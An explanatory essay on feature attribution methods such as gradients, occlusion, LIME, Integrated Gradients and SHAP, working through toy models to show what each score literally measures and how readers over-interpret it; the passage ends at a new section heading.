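# From attribution scores to claims about what a model uses

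## What is an attribution score, and what do people conclude from it?

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They assign a number, called an attribution score, to each part of the model's input, such as each word of a sentence or each pixel of an image. Researchers developed them because the most accurate models, especially neural networks, are too complicated for a person to work out the reasons for a prediction from the model's parameters. Developers now use the scores to debug models, auditors use them to look for discrimination, and scientists sometimes use them to learn about the subject that a model makes predictions about.

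*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives a typical case. It uses a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that was trained further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One review calls the plot shaky but the script "still memorable for some great one-liners". The model correctly classifies it as positive. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives "memorable" a score of 0.48, "great" 0.37, "for" −0.02, "one-liners" −0.14 and "shaky" −0.39. Positive scores count towards the prediction and negative scores count against it.

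Five SHAP scores from one sentence are not enough to show that the model recognises how much highly positive words contribute and ignores stop words, the small grammatical words such as "for". That conclusion covers every positive word and every stop word, and its verbs, "recognises" and "ignores", appear nowhere in the definition of SHAP. It also doesn't account for the negative score of "one-liners", which the reviewer praises. The conclusion is still easy to accept because a good sentiment classifier ought to behave that way.

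### Models, baselines and value functions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a number. If the model sorts inputs into classes, the number may be the probability of one class or its logit, the raw value that a network converts into a probability. A feature is one part of the input that receives a score. In text, features are usually words or tokens, the units that a language model processes, which are often pieces of words. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which makes it possible to apply calculus to a sentence.

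A score also needs a baseline, written $x'$, to compare the prediction with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace this need to how people ordinarily assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for images and an embedding of zeros for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other options: the average of the data, inputs drawn from the training set, and tailored references such as a blurred image or a paraphrase of the sentence.

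Some methods also need the model's output when only some features are present, and most models can't run on half an input. A value function $v(S)$ settles what the output counts as when only the features in the set $S$ are there. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common versions:

- Fill the gaps from a single baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.
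- Fill the gaps from many reference inputs in turn and average the outputs, whether or not the fillers suit the features that remain.
- Average only over inputs that agree with the features that remain: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

Suppose "shaky" is missing from the review. The first version replaces it with a blank, the second with words drawn at random from other reviews, and the third with words that plausibly occur in that sentence. The second and third agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not.

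### Five scores

The gradient score rests on an analogy with linear models. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and take the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the derivatives of the output supply the weights. For text, a common version takes the length of the vector of derivatives with respect to the token's embedding:

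$$\text{gradient score}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

The score measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the word's embedding. It has no sign, so a word that supports the prediction and one that counts against it can get the same score.

The occlusion score comes from removing a feature and running the model again:

$$\text{occlusion score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

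Here $x_{-i}$ is the input without feature $i$, so the score is how much the output drops when only that word is removed. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored words in film reviews with a variant that tracks how well the model does on the correct label. Negative scores helped find errors. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scored −0.82 because the model came closer to the right answer without it.

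LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the model with a simpler one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The method deletes random subsets of the words, records the model's output on each thinned-out sentence, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - b - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

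In this expression $z$ is a copy of the sentence with some words removed, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words it kept, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight $z$ gets for its closeness to the original. The score of word $i$ is the coefficient $w_i$, which is how much the word's presence contributes in a linear approximation to the model's behaviour around this sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can receive a coefficient, so that people can understand the explanation. *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations*, a set of tutorial slides by Zhou, shows some of the kind of outputs that LIME reduces to one number per word. Its example is a four-word sentence that calls something good and beautiful. The model's output is 0.49 for the empty string, 0.52 for "and" alone, 0.9 for "beautiful" alone and 0.89 for the sentence without "beautiful".

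Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to repair a weakness of the plain gradient. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the output there differs from its starting value by the full amount. Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

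The change in this feature accounts for this much of the change in output as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Features take the place of the players. With $d$ features, the set $N$ containing all of them, the score of feature $i$ is

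$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. The value is therefore the average change in output when feature $i$ joins, taken over all possible orders. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at twenty, so software usually estimates the value from a sample, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

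Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a family of such methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They start from the model's average output and use the third value function in the list above, though several of their estimation methods assume that the features are independent. They proved that, among methods whose scores add up as in a linear formula, only Shapley values have three properties they consider desirable. People often cite this theorem as a reason to trust SHAP over its rivals, but it holds for a given value function, and Sarpong and Commey point out that it does not determine which function to use.

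### Completeness

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values share a property called completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

When the baseline is an average over many inputs, the average output replaces $f(x')$. Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference in output because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the gradient along the path from $x'$ to $x$ gives $f(x) - f(x')$. For Shapley values, features are added one at a time, and each feature's contribution starts where the previous one ended. The contributions therefore sum to the full difference in any order, and averaging over orders doesn't change the sum.

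The other three scores don't have this property in general. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. Setting either feature to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature has an occlusion score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but the total change is 1. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME scores, with the usual settings, can also fail to sum to the total change.

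Completeness lets people read a score as an amount. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), each score can count as a portion of the change in output because the scores together account for all of it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes much the same point, saying that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of attributions.

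Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, not how it is divided among the features, and the sum itself depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the same product $x_1 x_2$ to illustrate this. From the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both sets of scores are complete, and the model and the prediction are the same in both cases. Someone who sees only the second set might well conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores the first feature.

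### From mathematical description to high-level interpretation

Zhou and colleagues have a compact way of describing what happens between the score and the conclusion. A local explanation, meaning one that concerns a single input, is a "mathematical description" (MD) of some aspect of the model's behaviour. The gradient describes sensitivity to tiny changes, and occlusion describes the effect of zeroing out an embedding. People then attach a "high-level interpretation" (HL) to the description, typically that the word is important. The whole train of thought is

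$$x \rightarrow \text{MD} \rightarrow \text{HL}$$

and the researchers call it, in parentheses, "unconscious". Mathematics governs the first arrow. Nothing comparable governs the second, and most people don't notice that they are taking a step.

Specialists also interpret attribution scores as measures of contribution. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the gradient score to text. They write that the size of the derivative indicates how sensitive the decision is to a change in one dimension of a word's embedding, and in the same sentence that it shows how much the dimension "contributes to the final decision". Contribution is an interpretation of the sensitivity that the derivative measures.

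Their own results include a case where the scores did not match what the network used. A simple recurrent network classified the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, although the gradient scores were low for the first clause and high for the second. When the researchers ran the second clause by itself, the network confidently called it positive, so the negative verdict must have come from the low-scoring words. A reader going by the scores would naturally suppose that the network had passed over those words. Li and colleagues saw the problem and described first derivatives as only a rough approximation to what each part contributes.

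People seldom stop at one sentence, either. They want to answer general questions about the model, such as whether it relies on spurious cues, discriminates against a protected group, or has picked up a regularity that science has missed. MIT's *Unpacking black-box models*, a news article on the EXSUM work, describes how people usually generalise. Someone sees positive words such as "flawless" or "charming" highlighted in one review and assumes that all positive words push the model towards a positive verdict. Zhou and colleagues object that this involves two informal steps, first interpreting each score and then generalising from those interpretations. They would rather generalise over the scores first, in rules that data can contradict, and interpret afterwards.

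### Five kinds of claim

The interpretations themselves differ in what they assert. The scores for the film review could lead someone to any of these:

| Kind of claim | Example sentence | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| The word mattered here | "'Memorable' contributed to this positive verdict." | One prediction, under some definition of contributing |
| The output would change without it | "Take out 'memorable' and the verdict turns negative." | The same sentence minus the word |
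| The word alone would suffice | "'Memorable' is enough for a positive verdict." | Inputs that keep the word and drop or vary the rest |
| The model relies on such words in general | "The model goes by strongly positive words." | The model's behaviour over many inputs |
| The word matters in the world | "Reviewers who write 'memorable' liked the film." | Reviewers and films |

The first conclusion is the most common. It is also the vaguest, because "contributed" means something different under each of the five formulas. People easily move from it to the second. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people often read scores causally, expecting changes to high-scoring words to affect the output more than changes to low-scoring ones. This is close to the definition of occlusion scores, at least when the change is a deletion,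 but it is an extra assumption for the other scores.

A word can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. In Zhou's four-word sentence, "beautiful" alone brings the output to 0.9, enough for a positive prediction, but the sentence without it still reaches 0.89. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives a similar example of a film that is "great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one of the adjectives doesn't change the prediction. An occlusion score near zero for "superb" would be accurate there, but it would still be strange to conclude that "superb" didn't matter.

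Some recent work scores necessity and sufficiency separately. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) adopts definitions from earlier work by Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues. The necessity score comes from searching for inputs that change the model's output when only the feature in question can vary. The sufficiency score comes from holding that feature fixed while the rest vary. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also defines the two separately and lets users choose either or both, depending on their causal question. The Shapley value combines them. One term of its sum is the feature's effect when it is added first, with everything else absent. Another is its effect when it is added last, which is an occlusion score under the same value function. Each has a weight of $1/d$, and you can't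 tell from the final number which of them produced it.

A claim that a model relies on a feature in general needs different evidence from a claim about one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the original LIME paper that an explanation can be accurate near one input and wrong about the model overall, because features that matter globally may be irrelevant to a particular prediction, and vice versa.

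Their best-known example also shows that a model can rely on words unrelated to its subject. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier used the word even though it has nothing to do with atheism. The scores were useful here because anyone who knows the subject can see from them that something has gone wrong. With an unfamiliar subject, such as a disease whose causes nobody knows, people could mistake the same kind of score for a discovery.

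*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds a reason for caution that doesn't depend on bad data. It compared accurate models from different families (decision trees, linear models and neural networks) and found that models with the same predictions can have different feature attributions. In its most tightly controlled comparison, attributions agreed perfectly within each family but often differed between families, although the paper acknowledges that attributions were also unstable across neural networks. If two equally good predictors of the same outcome have different attributions, neither set can simply be taken as a list of what matters in the world. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude from the mathematics that most attribution scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, which researchers rarely state.

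### A correct score and a supported claim

Discussions of attribution tend to conflate whether a score is right with which claim it supports. A score is right if the software computed the formula correctly and the result is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output.

Most research has addressed the first question, but faithfulness is hard to check. Zhou and Shah call the task "fundamentally ill-posed" because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the top-scoring words and measuring how far the output falls. But a good answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. In the "I hate the movie" case, better arithmetic would not have made it right to conclude that the network had ignored the first clause. Schuff and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they note that people may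 take even an entirely faithful explanation to mean something else.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that SHAP scores can mislead about which features matter even when they are computed exactly. Its examples are small models, including a regression with only two features, for which the exact scores can be worked out. SHAP software only approximates Shapley values, which the paper says makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. The paper notes, in a somewhat exasperated tone, that SHAP keeps growing in popularity anyway.

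*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that scores computed after training do not identify the quantities they are supposed to measure, because nothing in ordinary training makes a model's gradients informative or its outputs on corrupted sentences meaningful. It proposes building the attributions into training. That may work for new models, but people will still draw conclusions from scores for existing ones. Even in a model built to have valid attributions, a score of 0.48 for "memorable" could mean that the word was necessary, that it was sufficient, or something else.

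## What does each kind of score literally say?

The network behind the score of 0.48 for "memorable" is too large to check by hand, so this section uses two toy models with two words each to show what each kind of score measures and leaves out.

### Two words, two models

Suppose a film review contains the words "great" and "superb". Let $x_1$ be 1 if "great" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $x_2$ do the same for "superb". The review is then the input $(1,1)$, and the baseline is a review with neither word, $(0,0)$. The OR model outputs 1, meaning positive, if a review contains either word. The AND model outputs 1 only if it contains both. Gradients need formulas that also work between 0 and 1, so take

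$$f_{\text{OR}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{AND}} = x_1x_2$$

The models give the same output for this review and for the baseline. Their outputs differ only for reviews with exactly one of the words, which OR classifies as positive and AND does not. Both formulas treat the two words alike, so we only need to calculate the score of "great".

The derivative of OR with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 when "superb" is present. The derivative of AND is $x_2$, which is 1. Occlusion gives the same pair of numbers. If you delete "great", OR still outputs 1 because of "superb", so the drop is $1 - 1 = 0$, but AND falls to 0, so the drop is $1 - 0 = 1$.

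You can also run the test in reverse, starting from the empty review and adding only "great". The output of OR then rises from 0 to 1, while the output of AND stays at 0.

The Shapley value averages these two tests, because "great" can join either before "superb" or after it:

$$\text{OR: } \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12 \qquad\qquad \text{AND: } \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = \tfrac12$$

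Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the review along the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, so that both words fade in together:

$$\text{OR: } \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 \qquad\qquad \text{AND: } \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

Under OR, "great" gets most of its credit early on the path, and under AND it gets most of it late. The integral sums the credit over the whole path, so the final score doesn't show this difference.

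If LIME weights all four versions of the review equally, the best-fitting coefficient for "great" is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For OR that is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and for AND it is $\tfrac12 - 0 = \tfrac12$. The fitted formulas differ only in their constant term, 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND, which isn't the score of any word. In practice, LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original. As the weight shifts away from the empty review, the score moves towards the occlusion score, 0 for OR and 1 for AND, so the choice of weights also affects what a LIME score means.

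| Score for "great" | OR | AND | What the number literally means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | With both words present, the output changes at this rate when $x_1$ changes very slightly. |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | Deleting "great" and keeping "superb" lowers the output by this much. |
| Word alone | 1 | 0 | Adding "great" to the empty review raises the output by this much. |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | Averaged over the orders of adding the words, the output rises by this much when "great" joins. |
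| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | As both words fade in together, the change in "great" accounts for this much of the rise. |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | In the linear formula that best fits the four versions, the presence of "great" adds this much. |

### Four meanings of "important"

All the numbers in the table are correct, and someone could describe any of the non-zero ones by saying that "great" was important. But "important" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the word is necessary, which occlusion checks, or that it is sufficient, which the word-alone test checks. It can mean that the output is locally sensitive to the word, which the gradient measures. Or it can mean that the word receives a share of the credit for the total change, which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients calculate.

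The word "great" is sufficient but not necessary in the OR model, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND model. Its score is 0.5 in both, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether a model needs the word. A better way of dividing credit wouldn't help. The total change is 1 in both models and the two words are interchangeable, so any method that has completeness and treats interchangeable words alike must give each word half.

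Sensitivity and necessity coincide in these two models, but they often differ. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For a person with $x = 1$, three correct scores for this feature differ. The output is 2, its maximum, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. The gradient is 0 because the curve is flat at its peak. Replacing $x$ with its mean lowers the output to 1, so the occlusion score with that replacement is 1.

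Shapley values can also hide differences between features. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, whatever its own value. With two such features, 100 and 0.01, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5.

People often care more about necessity than about credit. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of explanation, in which a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because it is always required and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, Shapley values split the credit, giving ⅔ to the temperature and ⅙ to each mutation. That ranking is sensible, but the ⅔ doesn't show that the temperature was indispensable.

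The split can also go badly wrong as a guide to what matters. The two-feature regression in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. Take the input $(1,1)$. Keeping $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the output, and changing $x_2$ alone does nothing, so $x_1$ is both necessary and sufficient and $x_2$ is neither. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ brings the expected output to 1.25, and knowing that $x_1 = 1$ brings it to exactly 1. The SHAP scores are therefore

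$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0 \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The only feature that matters, $x_1$, gets a score of zero because its effect is positive when the features are added in one order and negative in the other, and the two cancel. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already proved that there are models where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and it argues on that basis for abandoning Shapley values as a measure of importance. The proof doesn't show how often trained models behave like this, but it does rule out reading a score of zero as "the model doesn't use this feature". The zero is correct in its literal sense, which is that the average effect of adding $x_1$ is zero.

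For the film review, the score of 0.48 for "memorable" means roughly that if we add the review's words in random order, the output rises by 0.48 on average when we add "memorable". The number depends on what stands in for the words we haven't added yet.

### When one feature copies another

The stand-ins matter most when features are related. Suppose a model reads only the first of two features, so that $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the second feature always equals the first, as when a table records the same answer in two columns. Each is 1 or −1 equally often, so the average output is 0. Both features are 1 for the person whose prediction needs explaining.

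Two of the value functions described earlier give different Shapley values here. Independent filling, usually called the interventional approach, replaces the removed features' values without regard to the features that remain. Conditioning, also called the observational approach, uses only values that fit the remaining features.

| Features present | Output with independent filling | Output with conditioning |
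|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in one row. If we know only that $x_2 = 1$, independent filling draws $x_1$ at random and gets 0 on average. With conditioning, $x_1$ must be 1 as well, since the columns always match. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\text{Independent filling: } \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \quad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

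$$\text{Conditioning: } \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12, \quad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12$$

So a feature that the model never reads gets half the credit, even though the calculation is exact. The comparison point is also a little odd, because the model never produces the average output of 0 on this data. Kumar and colleagues note more generally that the "expected" output may be one that nobody who understands the situation would expect.

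In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a version of this example with the values 0 and 1 to argue that conditioning is a mistake. The result looks like a contradiction, because Shapley values are supposed to give zero to any player who never contributes. They answer that this guarantee applies to the value function, not the model. Under conditioning, learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and changes the expected output, so $x_2$ does contribute in the game the theorem describes. The theorem holds, but it doesn't guarantee what most SHAP users want, which is a score of zero for any feature the model ignores.

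### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing and colleagues base their case for independent filling on causality. The numbers entered into a program cause its output, so to find out what one of them does, you set it by hand and leave the others as they were, which breaks its link with the rest. Merely observing a feature's value is different, because you also learn something about the other features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditioning and used independent filling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately are making it worse.

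*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. It calls independent filling "true to the model" because only features that the model reads can get credit, and conditioning "true to the data" because features that carry the same information share the credit.

Their example for the first purpose is a bank. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another, and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. This is sensible but not very surprising, because in a linear model the Shapley value under independent filling is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the feature's weight times its distance from the average.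 Setting the feature to its average changes the model's raw output by exactly that amount, so the test measures the same quantity that independent filling uses to rank the features.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the other purpose with real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by Shapley values with conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking them with independent filling. A biologist looking for genes to test would want the ranking with conditioning, because they don't care which of several similar genes the lasso happened to pick.

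Another result in the same paper weakens this argument for conditioning. When the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over similar features, independent filling also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditioning took six hours. If you want credit to spread across related features, you may do better to train a model that uses all of them.

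Conditioning could also warn an auditor that a model is indirectly tracking a sensitive attribute its developers removed, and this use is harder to replace. The classic case of such tracking is redlining, where lenders used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from about 25,500 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Independent filling gives body mass index a score of zero, while conditioning gives it some of the credit because it is related to features the model does have. This credit is false as a description of the model's inputs, but it points to possible stand-ins for the missing feature. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

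The strongest objection to independent filling is that it runs the model on inputs that can't exist. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. If you keep the first two columns and draw the third at random, the row will almost certainly break that rule. The model has never seen such a row in training, so its output there may have little to do with how it handles real cases, yet the scores depend on that output. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial rows that SHAP generates.

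Conditioning avoids impossible rows, but it makes scores depend on how many copies of a feature you include. Take the product $x_1x_2$ with two unrelated features that average zero, and an input where both are 1. Each feature gets a score of ½. Now add a column that exactly copies $x_2$. Kumar and colleagues' formulas give ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅙ each to $x_2$ and its copy. The model's behaviour on real data hasn't changed, but the score for $x_1$ is now four times the score for $x_2$. Together, $x_2$ and its copy get ⅓, down from the ½ that $x_2$ got alone. If $x_2$ were a protected attribute, an audit that included the copy would report a much smaller role for the attribute than an audit that left the copy out.

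Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent filling and conditioning a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance. Chen and colleagues reply that the two methods don't contradict each other, because each gives a meaningful answer to a different question. Both points seem partly right. Independent filling seems better suited to finding which inputs a model reads, since conditioning can credit a feature that the model never receives. But independent filling can't show what information a decision reflects, and neither method is safe when features are strongly related and nobody has checked how.

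*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice between independent filling and conditioning as a source of controversy and runs its own tests with both. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rejects both. If $x_1$ partly causes $x_2$, independent filling misses the effect that $x_1$ has through $x_2$, while conditioning credits $x_2$ with effects of $x_1$, even though $x_2$ does not influence $x_1$. The paper instead assigns credit to each causal link between features, which requires a correct diagram of what causes what. Such diagrams are rarely available, so the difficulty remains, but the method makes it explicit.

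Many published scores come with too little information to tell what they measure. Sarpong and Commey point out that "the Shapley value" of a feature isn't a determinate quantity unless the researcher names the value function. Naming the software doesn't always identify the function either, because TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, offers both options.

### From the model to the world

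Even a fully specified score describes a model, but people often want to know about patients, borrowers or genes. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim that they say have appeared in published applied papers, though they don't name the papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that increasing the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They consider all three unsupported without strong extra assumptions.

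They are perhaps too hard on the claim that a feature caused a prediction. If someone deletes a word, reruns the model and sees the output fall, then the word made a difference to it in an ordinary causal sense. Janzing and colleagues also use "cause" this way, and they stress that they mean only the program's inputs and output, not anything outside the computer. The claim becomes doubtful when the score is a share of credit. In the OR model, "great" has a Shapley value of 0.5, but deleting it doesn't change the output.

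Reading a Shapley value as the effect of one more unit of a feature confuses an amount with a rate. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points to a risk score for every year of age. For a person ten years older than average, the Shapley value of age under independent filling is $2 \times 10 = 20$, but one more year would add only 2 points. For a person of average age, the Shapley value is 0, although the model still adds 2 points for every year of age.

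The sentence about the underlying phenomenon can be false even when the model is perfect and every score is correct. This can happen when the model uses what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that has no link to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age, while blood pressure tends to rise with age. A reading of 150 may therefore be a warning sign in a young patient but unremarkable in an old one, so a good model has to correct for age to isolate the part of the reading that is related to the disease.

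The arithmetic is simple in the version that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use. Let $z$ be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the others, and let $\eta$ be the shift in blood pressure that comes from age. Then

$$x_1 = z + \eta \qquad\qquad x_2 = \eta \qquad\qquad x_1 - x_2 = z$$

In the illustration, $x_1$ is blood pressure and $x_2$ is age, both scaled so that the average is 0. Age alone is no better than guessing, and blood pressure alone is useful but noisy. A model that subtracts one from the other is right every time.

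An older patient who has the disease might have $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$. The inputs are then 4 for blood pressure and 3 for age, and the output is $4 - 3 = 1$. Under independent filling, the Shapley values are 4 for blood pressure and −3 for age. The age score is correct, since the model subtracts 3 on account of age. But age has nothing to do with the disease, and someone who saw these scores would naturally conclude that old age protects against it.

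Ignoring features with low scores doesn't solve the problem. When the noise in the two features is only partly shared, Wilming and colleagues show that the best linear model has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in $x_1$ and the noise in $x_2$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of that noise. If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature is three times as noisy as the suppressor, the suppressor gets 2.4 times as much weight as the only feature with any information about the outcome. It would then come top of many lists of important features.

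Wilming and colleagues derived that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. SHAP does this whether it fills in missing features conditionally or independently. With conditioning, age gets no credit when it joins first, because age alone tells you nothing about the disease, but it gets credit when it joins after blood pressure because it then reduces the remaining uncertainty. A method that is "true to the data" can therefore give credit to features that are unrelated to the outcome on their own.

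The usual checks don't catch the error because they test a different claim, that the model depends on the feature. Deleting the suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, so a method that gave it a high score correctly passes the deletion test for faithfulness.

Haufe and colleagues propose a stricter requirement: a feature should get a non-zero score only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. Some methods meet it in the simple linear case. The Pattern method, for instance, scores each feature by how strongly it varies with the model's output, so age gets exactly zero. This would help a scientist looking for risk factors, but an engineer who stopped collecting patients' ages because of the zero would make the model less accurate. Haufe and colleagues are right that many uses of attribution depend on a link with the outcome, but their requirement doesn't suit every use,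 and they themselves say that different people need different kinds of explanation.

It is also unclear how common strong suppressors are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in synthetic data built to contain them, but concedes that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. Wilming and colleagues note that real suppressors will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. For images, *Feature salience* (2026) also reports that scores depended mainly on structural properties of the picture, not on the associations the models had learned. If so, the scores would be a poor guide to the model as well as to the world.

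Even a real association between a feature and the outcome wouldn't show that changing the feature changes the outcome. A symptom can predict a disease well because the disease causes it. As Haufe and colleagues observe, treating the symptom may change the model's output without affecting the disease. A claim about what would help a patient therefore needs evidence about causes, which the model's scores can't provide.

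Suppressors also make it less clear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the example where the subtraction is exact, changing only the number in the age column changes the output. But when a patient grows older, their blood pressure rises by the extra amount subtracted, so the output doesn't change. The model takes age as an input, but its predictions are independent of age. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be exploiting a link between sex and job performance in the training data, or it might be using the attribute to remove the influence of sex from another measurement, such as a test on which one group scores lower for reasons unrelated to the job. The score for sex could be the same in both cases.

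## How do raw scores become a highlighted word?

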